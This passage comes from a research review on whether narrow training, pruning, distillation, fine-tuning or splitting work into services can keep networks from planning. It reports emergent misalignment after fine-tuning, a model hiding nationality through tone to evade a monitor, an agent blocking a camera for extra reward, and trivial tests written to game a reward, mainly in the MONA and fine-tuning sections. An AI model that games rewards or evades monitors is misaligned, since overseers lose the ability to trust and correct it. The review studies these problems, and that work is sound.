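| 32,000 | 25.1 | 24.7 |

The network trained on 128 mazes seems to recognise a maze and recall it, while the network trained on 32,000 learns the layout of a new maze as it goes. When the researchers shuffled some of the earlier images, the second network's performance dropped more, which suggests that it relied more on those images.

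Wang and colleagues also tested whether the similarity of the examples matters. They used cart-poles (simulated carts that balance a pole) and varied gravity, the masses and the pole's length. A network trained on 8,000 cart-poles from a narrow range of settings did about as well as one trained on 16 from a wide range. A network trained on 8,000 from the wide range did much better than either. Counting training examples can therefore greatly overstate how broad a task is.

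These networks only made predictions. Guez and colleagues trained networks to choose actions in Sokoban, using training sets of 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. They compared their usual network with a smaller one whose single layer runs only once per move.

With 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. This reverses the regression results, where larger networks relied more on what they had stored. Perhaps the larger Sokoban network generalised better because its extra layers and passes gave it room for a general procedure, but the experiment can't confirm this.

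Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than networks trained on a larger set. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to help a network progress to harder ones, much as a mixture of short and long problems helped networks learn to search graphs. Whether or not the networks trained on 1,000 levels planned, they are poor examples of doing a narrow task well without planning.

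Success on new levels, which Guez and colleagues treated as a behavioural sign of planning, is an imperfect guide to whether a network plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a network that plans on ordinary levels by building levels in which the player must push boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. It solved levels with up to five lanes on a 15×15 board but failed on larger ones. A network with good rules of thumb could also solve many new levels without planning.

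There is some evidence that planning and generalisation occur together in networks trained on the full set of levels. Guez and colleagues' larger network lost only 3.5% of its performance when levels had seven boxes instead of the usual four. Bush and colleagues inspected a similar network on levels with five and six boxes and found that it still formed routes connecting boxes to targets. No one has done the same inspection on networks trained on 1,000 or 10,000 levels.

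*Planning with Transformers* (2026) reduced the training set much further, from 500 puzzles of each size to 5. In a block-stacking task, the model never failed until the training set fell to 100 of each size. In a task of sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping part of it, the model almost never failed with 100 or more, but failed most tests with 5. The experiment measured only the success rate, so the models that did well could have succeeded in different ways.

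*Understanding RL Vision* comes closest to testing both breadth and internal computation. It studied networks that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over hazards to reach a coin. The researchers trained each network on between 100 and 100,000 levels. They then picked out eight features from a middle layer of each network, and two of the researchers judged how many made sense, for example by consistently responding to the same kind of object. The table averages the results of two networks for each number of levels.

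| Training levels | New levels completed | Features that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the networks trained on 100 levels did their narrow task extremely well, unlike the Sokoban networks trained on 1,000. One of the 100-level networks seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

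This is the best evidence so far that training a network on fewer situations can replace general computation with memory while leaving it competent. But the evidence is indirect because the researchers looked for objects, not plans, so it is unclear whether even the network trained on 100,000 levels planned ahead. The scoring was subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers describe the results as mainly illustrative.

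### Broad tasks that need no planning

Models can also learn heuristics for a task with a huge number of situations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with about 6 to 70 billion weights solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =". There are about half a million additions with answers up to 1,000 alone, yet the models used heuristics rather than a general procedure like the one children learn at school.

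Instead, the models combined many rough rules. In one model, Llama3-8B, a neuron became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made all of those answers slightly more likely. Other neurons responded to other patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Several rules together can identify an answer that no single rule gives. In an invented example, if one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours 140 to 165, only 158 satisfies all three.

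About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate answers to arithmetic problems. Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic test to classify the most important neurons, and 91% matched a recognisable heuristic. The same kind of mechanism explained most of the model's correct answers early in training, so it did not replace an earlier algorithm. However, the researchers studied only problems that the models got right, and the heuristics may be less reliable across all arithmetic.

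*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reaches a similar conclusion about a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of the opponent's discs. The network has to work out the current position from the moves so far. According to the paper, it does this with many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

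One commenter on that post thought the heuristics might be close to the best solution available to this architecture. Another suggested testing for grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns a general rule after much more training. If grokking occurred here, the heuristics would only be a stage in training.

The arithmetic and Othello tasks present many different situations, but planning would not help in either because no later choice affects whether an output is correct. The answer to 226 − 68 depends only on the two numbers and the sign between them. In Othello, the moves already made determine whether a move is legal, and the network doesn't have to evaluate whether the move is good.

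These examples therefore show that a network can do broad tasks without planning, but they don't show planning disappearing as a task narrows. Even a complete algorithm for subtraction would not be a plan. The findings are evidence against the idea that variety alone leads networks towards compact general procedures. A network can handle a very large number of situations with many overlapping rules, especially when it can apply them all in parallel.

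An Othello network trained to win would be a useful comparison with the one that predicts legal moves. The board and rules would be the same, but the right output would depend on the opponent's replies. If only the network trained to win looked ahead, the likely reason would be that its best move depends on what happens later in the game.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied the breadth of a task and then looked for planning inside the trained networks. Sokoban would be a good place to start because the levels are public, the networks are small, and researchers already know what a plan looks like in the networks' activations.

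Researchers could train networks on 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 900,000 levels, with several random starting points for each number. The main obstacle is that reinforcement learning may fail on small sets, as it did with 1,000 levels. The networks could instead learn to imitate an expert's moves until each solves, say, 99% of its own training levels. Guez and colleagues used imitation successfully on small sets. Because imitation might change whether a network plans, some networks should also be trained by reinforcement learning on the set sizes where it works.

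They would then need to test each network on the levels it trained on, since those are the narrow task. A probe alone would not be enough. A network that had memorised a level might recall the whole route at once, and the probe would find the same arrows as in a network that had worked the route out. A recalled route would still count as look-ahead if it determined the next move, but the network could not produce one for an unfamiliar situation. Several tests together could distinguish the possibilities:

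| Test | Network that recalls routes | Network that follows rules of thumb | Network that works routes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for distant pushes | finds the route | finds little | finds the route |
| Block the route with a new wall | the old route remains | no distant route to change | a new route forms |
| Give extra time before the first move | little benefit | little benefit | more hard levels solved |

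The researchers should also check how much each network depends on its planned route. Erasing the memory of the channels that hold the plan made the full Sokoban network solve far fewer levels. If a network trained on 100 levels still solved those levels almost as well after the same intervention, that would be strong evidence that it could do the task without a stored plan.

A second set of networks should also train on 900,000 levels, but with levels that are narrow in different ways. Some levels could share the same walls, others could need only a few pushes, and others could have no traps, so that an early mistake would never make a level unsolvable. The cart-pole results suggest that 900,000 nearly identical levels might have the same effect as a much smaller set. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about long answers, training on a single level with a very long solution might still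 produce a planner.

Finally, the researchers should save copies of each network throughout training. A network might plan at first and later memorise its levels, as the Markov chain networks did when they switched circuits, and testing only the finished network would miss the change. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with networks of different sizes to find out whether extra capacity makes a network more likely to memorise, as in regression, or more likely to learn a general procedure, as the Sokoban results suggest.

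## Can a model be made to know only one narrow task?

In the Sokoban experiment proposed above, each network would learn only its own narrow task. Developers rarely build components that way. They usually give a small job, such as sorting emails, to a general language model that could also write poems and computer programs.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system specialised if outside users can ask it for only a few services, though it may still contain trillions of weights. The email sorter is specialised in this sense, but we can't tell from its small job whether it can plan. Splitting work into narrow jobs prevents planning only if the models that do the jobs are also narrow internally.

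Developers could train a new network on narrow data, delete parts of a general model (pruning), or train another network to imitate the general model on the task (distillation). They could also train the general model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). The option that takes the least work is to leave the model unchanged and give it a narrow prompt.

### Training on the hard task alone

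A network trained from scratch on one narrow task starts with no other abilities, but it may fail to learn the task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using puzzles about parity (whether a number is odd or even).

Each puzzle consists of a row of ones and zeros and a few switches. Each switch selects certain positions in the row, and the network must say whether those positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. If several switches are on, all their positions count. In this invented example, the row is 1 0 1 1 0 0 and there are two switches:

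| Switches on | Positions that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 4 | two | even |
| B | 3, 5 and 6 | one | odd |
| A and B | all six | three | odd |

The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which switch. Once it can answer for A and B separately, combining the answers is easy, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd.

In the main experiment, the rows had 64 positions and each of four switches selected four of them, so the full combination depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of puzzles, with equal numbers for each switch alone and for all four together. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the full combination, usually within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the full combination, and none learned it in two billion examples. The combination made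 up a fifth of the mixture, so the successful networks saw fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

The successful networks probably compute the answer for each switch in their first layer and combine the four answers in the second. Training only on the full combination doesn't reward a network for learning one switch's positions, because the parity of four positions gives no information about the parity of all 16. Xu and colleagues' graph networks failed for a similar reason when every branch had the same difficult length.

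Depth helped too. With one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned the combination from the mixture, and they took much longer. They still learned faster than networks trained on the combination alone, so the easy puzzles must also help in some way that doesn't depend on combining answers in a later layer.

Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how many real tasks have such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The Sokoban network also became very good at its game without training on anything else. Narrow training can work, but for some tasks a developer may have to teach a network more than the job requires.

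### Cutting down a general model

If each skill had its own neurons, developers could train a general model and then delete the neurons a particular task didn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate combinations of three switches each. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the first combination, then deleted the neurons whose removal changed it least.

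Accuracy fell quickly, but 1,000 further training steps on the first combination could restore it. That is too little training to learn the combination from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. Part of the unwanted skill often survived too. Even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without destroying the network's skill at the first combination, a little more training often restored some performance on the second. The two skills were harder to separate in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting weights.

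A penalty on the weights helped to separate them. The researchers trained the network further on the first combination, but now it had to minimise

error on the wanted task + λ × (sum over all neurons of √(w₁² + w₂² + …))

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights attached to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. Shrinking a neuron that does nothing for the wanted task lowers the penalty without hurting performance on that task, so training pushes whole neurons towards zero. After 10,000 steps of training with this penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. It is therefore possible, at least in a tiny network, to remove one skill and keep a related one.

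Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch on two more natural tasks. The first was recognising handwritten even digits. Pruning a network that could recognise all ten digits reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and fewer training examples than the other two methods. The second task was predicting the next token in Python programs. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning the language model Llama-3.2-1B and briefly retraining it worked better than distilling from a larger Llama model or training from scratch. The researchers call this result tentative, and they did not tune the training settings for each model.

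They also found that deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently does not keep its Python skills in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one that this method can find. They tested the pruned digit and Python models only on their narrow tasks, so those models, though small and competent, may still be able to do other things.

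The language models in Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, clearly still knew more than one narrow task. The method deletes neurons that matter little for a chosen language, subject and type of task. After losing a quarter of its parameters, Llama3-8B kept 83% to 92% of its average score on the specialised tests, depending on the kind of specialisation. It also kept 80% of its average score on general tests of science, mathematics and knowledge. Zhao and colleagues wanted to preserve general ability, but a developer who wants to remove planning can't assume that an "expert" model has lost much ability of any kind.

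Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow models depend on how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, developers should be able to transfer the few they need to a narrow model. If it relies on one unified algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to make. The separate circuits for rhymes and articles in language models support the first possibility, but only for very simple kinds of planning.

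### Starting again with a fresh network

Distillation needed more data than pruning in these comparisons, but it may leave less of the unwanted knowledge in the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

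When the researchers then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one improved much faster. It had kept some of its Korean even though its outputs no longer showed any. The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the bilingual model's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

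Two models can behave identically on a narrow task even though only one retains a wider ability. A developer usually won't have a perfect narrow model to copy, but Lee and colleagues got similar though less consistent results when the model being copied was a general one whose unwanted skill they had only suppressed. To reduce computation, they also developed a method that partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights, then retrains it to copy its outputs from before the scrambling. The more they scrambled the weights, the harder the skill was to recover. With the most scrambling, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation.

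These experiments removed languages and arithmetic but did not remove planning. A fresh student should not learn any planning that only other tasks need, because nothing in its training would reward it. But it could still learn to plan if planning helps it imitate the teacher. Leela, for example, was trained to imitate the results of a tree search and learned to look ahead.

A student can also acquire traits that its training data don't seem to contain. In subliminal learning, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher model can take on the teacher's preferences, such as a fondness for owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this happens mainly when teacher and student began with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and some capabilities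 can also pass between models this way. Both findings are further reasons to start the student from fresh random weights.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

Fine-tuning usually makes a model competent at a narrow task with much less effort, but it can also change the model's behaviour far beyond that task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code when given programming requests. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

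The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training domain. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and it did not clearly depend on model size. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the change.

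The most extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost general capability, which may have inflated its score. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B untouched, which might be why the model hardly changed.

Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads, but its spread seems to follow a pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the activations that different prompts produced before fine-tuning. The further a prompt was from the centre of the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Format mattered as well as content, and changes such as rewriting medical advice as code reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the results can depend on superficial features such as the length of the training responses.

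In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. This suggests that the training changes mechanisms the model uses for many tasks, which would explain why its effects extend beyond the trained task.

The spread can also be hard to detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python strings, the figure rose to 22.3%. None of these experiments measured planning, but they show that an ordinary test can miss behavior that appears when the prompt resembles the training data.

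Fine-tuning can also harm a model's other abilities, which might seem useful for making a narrow model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that scores for general capabilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that performance collapsed on at least one other test in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task.

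But a low score doesn't mean the ability is gone. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on a new task, then briefly retrained it on half of the old task's data, and its accuracy on the other half returned to about 96%. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt is sometimes enough to bring back a lost ability. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on random answers to make them forget a skill, and probes could still read the correct answers from the activations almost as well as before. A fine-tuned specialist that fails a planning test may still contain most of what it needs to plan.

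### When a general model does a small job

A narrow prompt changes a model's activations but none of its weights. A general model asked to decide whether an email is a complaint therefore has the same planning circuits as before. Whether it uses them for this task is an open question.

Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 models relied on a planned noun to choose "an" but hardly at all to choose "a". A similar comparison could show whether a model does a whole subtask without using its planning circuit. Gemma-3-27B, for example, plans its rhymes, and five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme. Researchers could switch off those heads while the model sorts emails and again while it writes couplets. If the rhymes fail but the sorting doesn't change, sorting probably doesn't depend on that circuit. Without the couplets, the researchers couldn't tell an unused circuit from a failed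 ablation. They should also try inserting a different plan, because a circuit the model doesn't need for good performance might still be able to influence its output.

This would rule out only the rhyming circuit, which has little to do with emails. A model that answers only "complaint" or "not a complaint" has no later words to prepare for. A more relevant test would look for a representation of what the answer will lead to, such as whether the customer gets a refund. Researchers would then need to check whether changing that representation changes the answer when the email stays the same.

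Nobody seems to have done this for a language model working on a subtask. Even a clear result would apply only to the kinds of input the researchers tried. An unusual email could still activate a circuit that was idle on all the others, just as a request for Python strings brought out GPT-4o's misalignment. A model that never learned to plan wouldn't pose this risk, which is the main advantage of narrow training over narrow use.

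### The case for specialised systems

Specialised systems have other advantages, even if they still plan. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that larger models and more varied training data make it harder to protect private information and to detect examples that an attacker has planted. A component with one clear function is also easier to examine. The hash function SHA-256, for instance, does only one thing, so experts have studied it thoroughly and programmers use it widely.

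Specialisation also lets developers give each component only the access it needs. The email sorter needs the text of an email, but not the internet or the company's files, so the damage should be limited if an attacker takes control of it. The damage also depends on what happens to the sorter's output. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a language model whose replies are sent automatically could spread a malicious email from one inbox to the next, even if it has access to nothing else.

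El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss evidence against specialists. Stein's paradox, a statistical result, shows that when someone estimates three or more separate quantities, pooling the data can give a lower total error than estimating each one alone. They reply that this ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Both points are fair, but in making them, the researchers concede that a specialist may be less accurate. They also warn that an overspecialised tool can fail outside the conditions it was made for. Some jobs, including translation and drafting emails, are very hard to specify precisely, so it is hard to check whether a specialist does them correctly.

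Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) focus more directly on loss of control in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They mainly propose an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, but they also consider narrow agents. In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world, and removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control.

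Developers could limit an agent's intelligence by training it on limited data for one task or by distilling it from a general model. They could also restrict its actions, for example to driving a car or operating a laboratory robot. Bengio and colleagues also suggest letting an agent plan only over a short horizon, and using a trustworthy AI without goals of its own to check the agent's proposed actions.

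Limiting a model's training data restricts what it can plan about, but doesn't necessarily stop it from planning. The Sokoban network was trained on very limited data and still plans dozens of moves ahead, but only about boxes. It can't plan to deceive people or copy itself to another computer, because it has learned nothing about people or computers. That may be enough to prevent loss of control. A developer who wants a component with no planning at all would also have to choose a short-horizon task that doesn't reward looking ahead.

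Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training can't eliminate the risks of agency entirely. They also warn that narrow AIs could collude with one another, which testing each model separately might miss.

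## Can a large job be split so that no part plans?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest proposal for dividing work among narrow AI systems. Developers would build advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited job. Shah's 2019 summary, which has the same title, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Together, the services would do everything people want from a general AI, including developing new services. Hubinger and colleagues had this idea in mind when they suggested task restriction.

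Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translator takes in text and returns text. It might need to know a lot about history, psychology and engineering to do this well, but its job ends when it produces the translation.

### Why a service might not plan beyond its job

Drexler gives two main reasons to expect that such a service would not make long-term plans, however capable it was. One is that its goal is limited. Safety researchers worry that an AI with a far-reaching goal would try to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any such goal. A translator that only has to finish the current text has nothing to gain from either.

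The other reason is that every capability uses computation, so if developers train a system to do one job well with little computation, training should remove whatever the job doesn't use. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a car built for racing can't carry a load of passengers. Developers could also penalize computation during training by more than its real price, to remove irrelevant modelling and planning.

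The point about training has some experimental support, since a penalty on the weights removed an unneeded skill from Michaud and colleagues' tiny networks. But the argument doesn't apply to a general model given a narrow prompt.

Even if Drexler is right on both counts, this only rules out planning that doesn't help with the job. A service that translates rhyming verse would still benefit from choosing a rhyme before it writes the line. The Sokoban network was trained on a single game and learned to plan because planning helped it win. Drexler accepts that some services will plan, such as those for engineering design. His proposal is meant to keep each service from planning beyond its job. Whether developers can split a job so finely that no part plans is harder to answer and depends on the job.

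### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a job about as finely as possible. The job was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading language models of the time could usually write out a full solution for up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

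Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a language model for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and a program copied both into the next prompt. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, which wrote a few lines of working before each answer.

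Splitting the job was not enough, because a model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right would still make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. The researchers therefore asked for several answers to each step and accepted one only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

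1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999, this gives the following results over 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a wrong answer wins a given step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Voting also takes much less compute when the steps are small. At the same error rate per move, a call that made 10,000 moves in a row would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so getting several correct answers that agree would take several times as many calls.

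The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If a particular position leads the model to err every time, more votes may not help. The system therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, treating both as signs of error. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. An earlier version of the system had tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding them instead reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

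When the winning answer at each step had to lead by three votes, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model read a stack from the wrong end and took the bottom disk for the top one. In another failed answer, it tried to move a disk with a smaller one on top. These are mistakes in reading the board that looking further ahead would not have prevented.

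### The same procedure with three disks

A three-disk puzzle shows why each step is easy. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves disk 1, the smallest, one place along the cycle left, right, middle, left. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The table lists each stack from bottom to top.

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
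| Start | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1. Disk 1 to the right | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| 4. Disk 3 to the right | – | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to the right | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to the right | – | – | 3 2 1 |

At move 4, disk 1 has just moved, so another disk has to move. Disk 2 is stuck under disk 1, so it must be disk 3, which can only go to the right peg. Someone who saw only that position and the previous move could find the correct move without knowing the aim of the puzzle.

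The first move is harder without the procedure, because disk 1 can go to either empty peg and nothing on the board shows which is correct. If it goes to the middle peg and keeps cycling in that direction, the three-disk stack ends up on the middle peg after seven moves. The correct direction is reversed for an even number of disks, so the 20-disk puzzle has to begin with disk 1 going to the middle. A player who started in the wrong direction and followed the procedure would end up with the stack on the wrong peg after more than a million moves.

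The right first move therefore depends on a very distant consequence, but the procedure reduces the choice to whether the number of disks is odd or even. Whoever discovered the procedure had already worked out the consequences, so the million calls only had to apply it. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure deliberately, to test whether models could carry out a strategy separately from whether they could think of one.

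The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, as one would expect if no call had to consider the rest of the solution. The experiment shows that the steps can be done without planning, but the researchers did not examine the model's activations, so GPT-4.1-mini may still have represented later moves.

### Why single moves don't help in Sokoban or chess

The procedure made the Hanoi steps easy. Cutting the solution into single moves does not by itself shorten the horizon. The Sokoban network outputs one move at a time but still plans, because the right push depends on much later ones. If a different copy of the network chose each move, every copy would face the same problem. Leela's policy network also chooses one chess move at a time and looks ahead in some positions.

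No procedure like the one for the Towers of Hanoi is known for either game. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a quick rule that worked on every level would also give quick solutions to many problems that researchers believe are hard. There may be good rules for particular kinds of level, but a single network that had learned them wouldn't need to plan, so dividing the moves among several networks would add nothing.

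Voting would not make up for the missing procedure. Meyerson and colleagues require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. On the chess puzzles where Leela finds a winning move and then drops it, more votes from the same network would make the wrong move more certain to be chosen.

### A test for a successful split

These cases suggest that splitting a job removes the need for planning in a part only if someone can compute and check that part's correct output without considering consequences beyond it.

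| Part of a job | What determines the correct output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Hanoi move, with the procedure | the position and the previous move | passes |
| One Hanoi move, without it | where the stack will end up | fails |
| One push in Sokoban | whether the rest of the level can still be solved | fails |
| Walking to a given square in Sokoban without touching a box | the walls and boxes on the way | passes |
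| Deciding whether an email is a complaint | the email | passes |
| Deciding what to offer the customer | what the customer will do next | fails |

Being able to check a part's output matters as well as being able to compute it. It is easy to see whether a Sokoban push is legal, but confirming that it is a good push requires finding a way to finish the level. A developer who can judge a part only by how the whole job turns out will end up training the part on those results, which rewards it for looking ahead.

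A part that passes the test may still need to plan within its own limits. For example, walking to a given square can take a dozen steps around several obstacles. To be confident that a part has no use for planning, a developer also has to make that part's horizon very short. Richens and colleagues' theorem about immediate goals supports this, since an agent whose goals always depend on its next action doesn't need a world model.

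The way a developer divides the job matters more than the number of parts. Suppose each box in a Sokoban level has its own component. A component that considers only its own box will push it to the nearest target, even if this blocks the corridor for the next box. If one component chooses which box to push and in what direction, and another walks the player into position, the walking component passes the test. But the component that chooses the pushes still has to solve the level, so it does all the planning about boxes.

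### Who divides the work?

People wrote the procedure for the Towers of Hanoi and decided that each step should be one move. When a job has no known procedure, someone or something has to work out what the parts should be. This often requires planning, because the finished parts have to fit together. For example, an engineer who splits a program into modules has to anticipate what each module will need from the others.

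Ngo's main objections to Drexler's proposal, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), include that a service combining other services to do unfamiliar jobs would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to run for a very long time to carry out and monitor complicated plans. Ngo accepts that developers can keep many services limited and short-sighted, but doubts that they can do this with the one in charge. Ngo also thinks that many jobs don't divide cleanly. To write the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and it is hard to see how separate services for understanding and for writing could have shared that impression.

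One option is to split up the work of dividing the job, too. Meyerson and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve directly. With enough votes, it always multiplied five-digit numbers correctly and was right 95% of the time on six-digit numbers.

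Multiplication suits this method because one can check a split before solving either half. One can see that 47 × 86 equals 40 × 86 plus 7 × 86 without working out either product, so splitting the problem also passes the test. In Sokoban, by contrast, checking a proposal to finish one box before starting the next means finding out whether the second box will still have a way through.

Drexler's example of a divided job is engineering design. One component discusses the client's wishes, and another turns them into technical requirements. The core of the system then generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them against the requirements. This is still search, but much of it happens in the exchanges between components instead of inside any single network, so people can inspect the candidate designs and their scores.

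### Training for one step at a time

Developers can also leave the job whole and change how they train the model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this in *MONA* to prevent a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward for behaviour that its developers don't want. In the hacks they targeted, an early step sets up a later reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂ and r₃ are the next two, training tries to maximise

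r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, replaces everything after r₁ with an approval score a₁:

r₁ + a₁

An overseer, either a person or another AI system, bases this score on how useful the step seems likely to be, without seeing what happens afterwards. A model can therefore learn to take steps that only help later, but only if the overseer can recognise their value in advance.

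In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

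In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than the identical finances of an English one, whom it should reject. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

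The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode should end after one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect another reward. Agents optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but an agent optimised for one step at a time did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do its job, but they could still find a horizon long enough for the job and too short for the agent to learn the hack.

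MONA makes each step pass the test from the previous section by defining the correct output as whatever the overseer approves of at the time, so later events can't affect the reward. This works only if the approval doesn't depend on the outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The hack came back because the model learned in the first step to influence the fixed copy through the tone of the summary.

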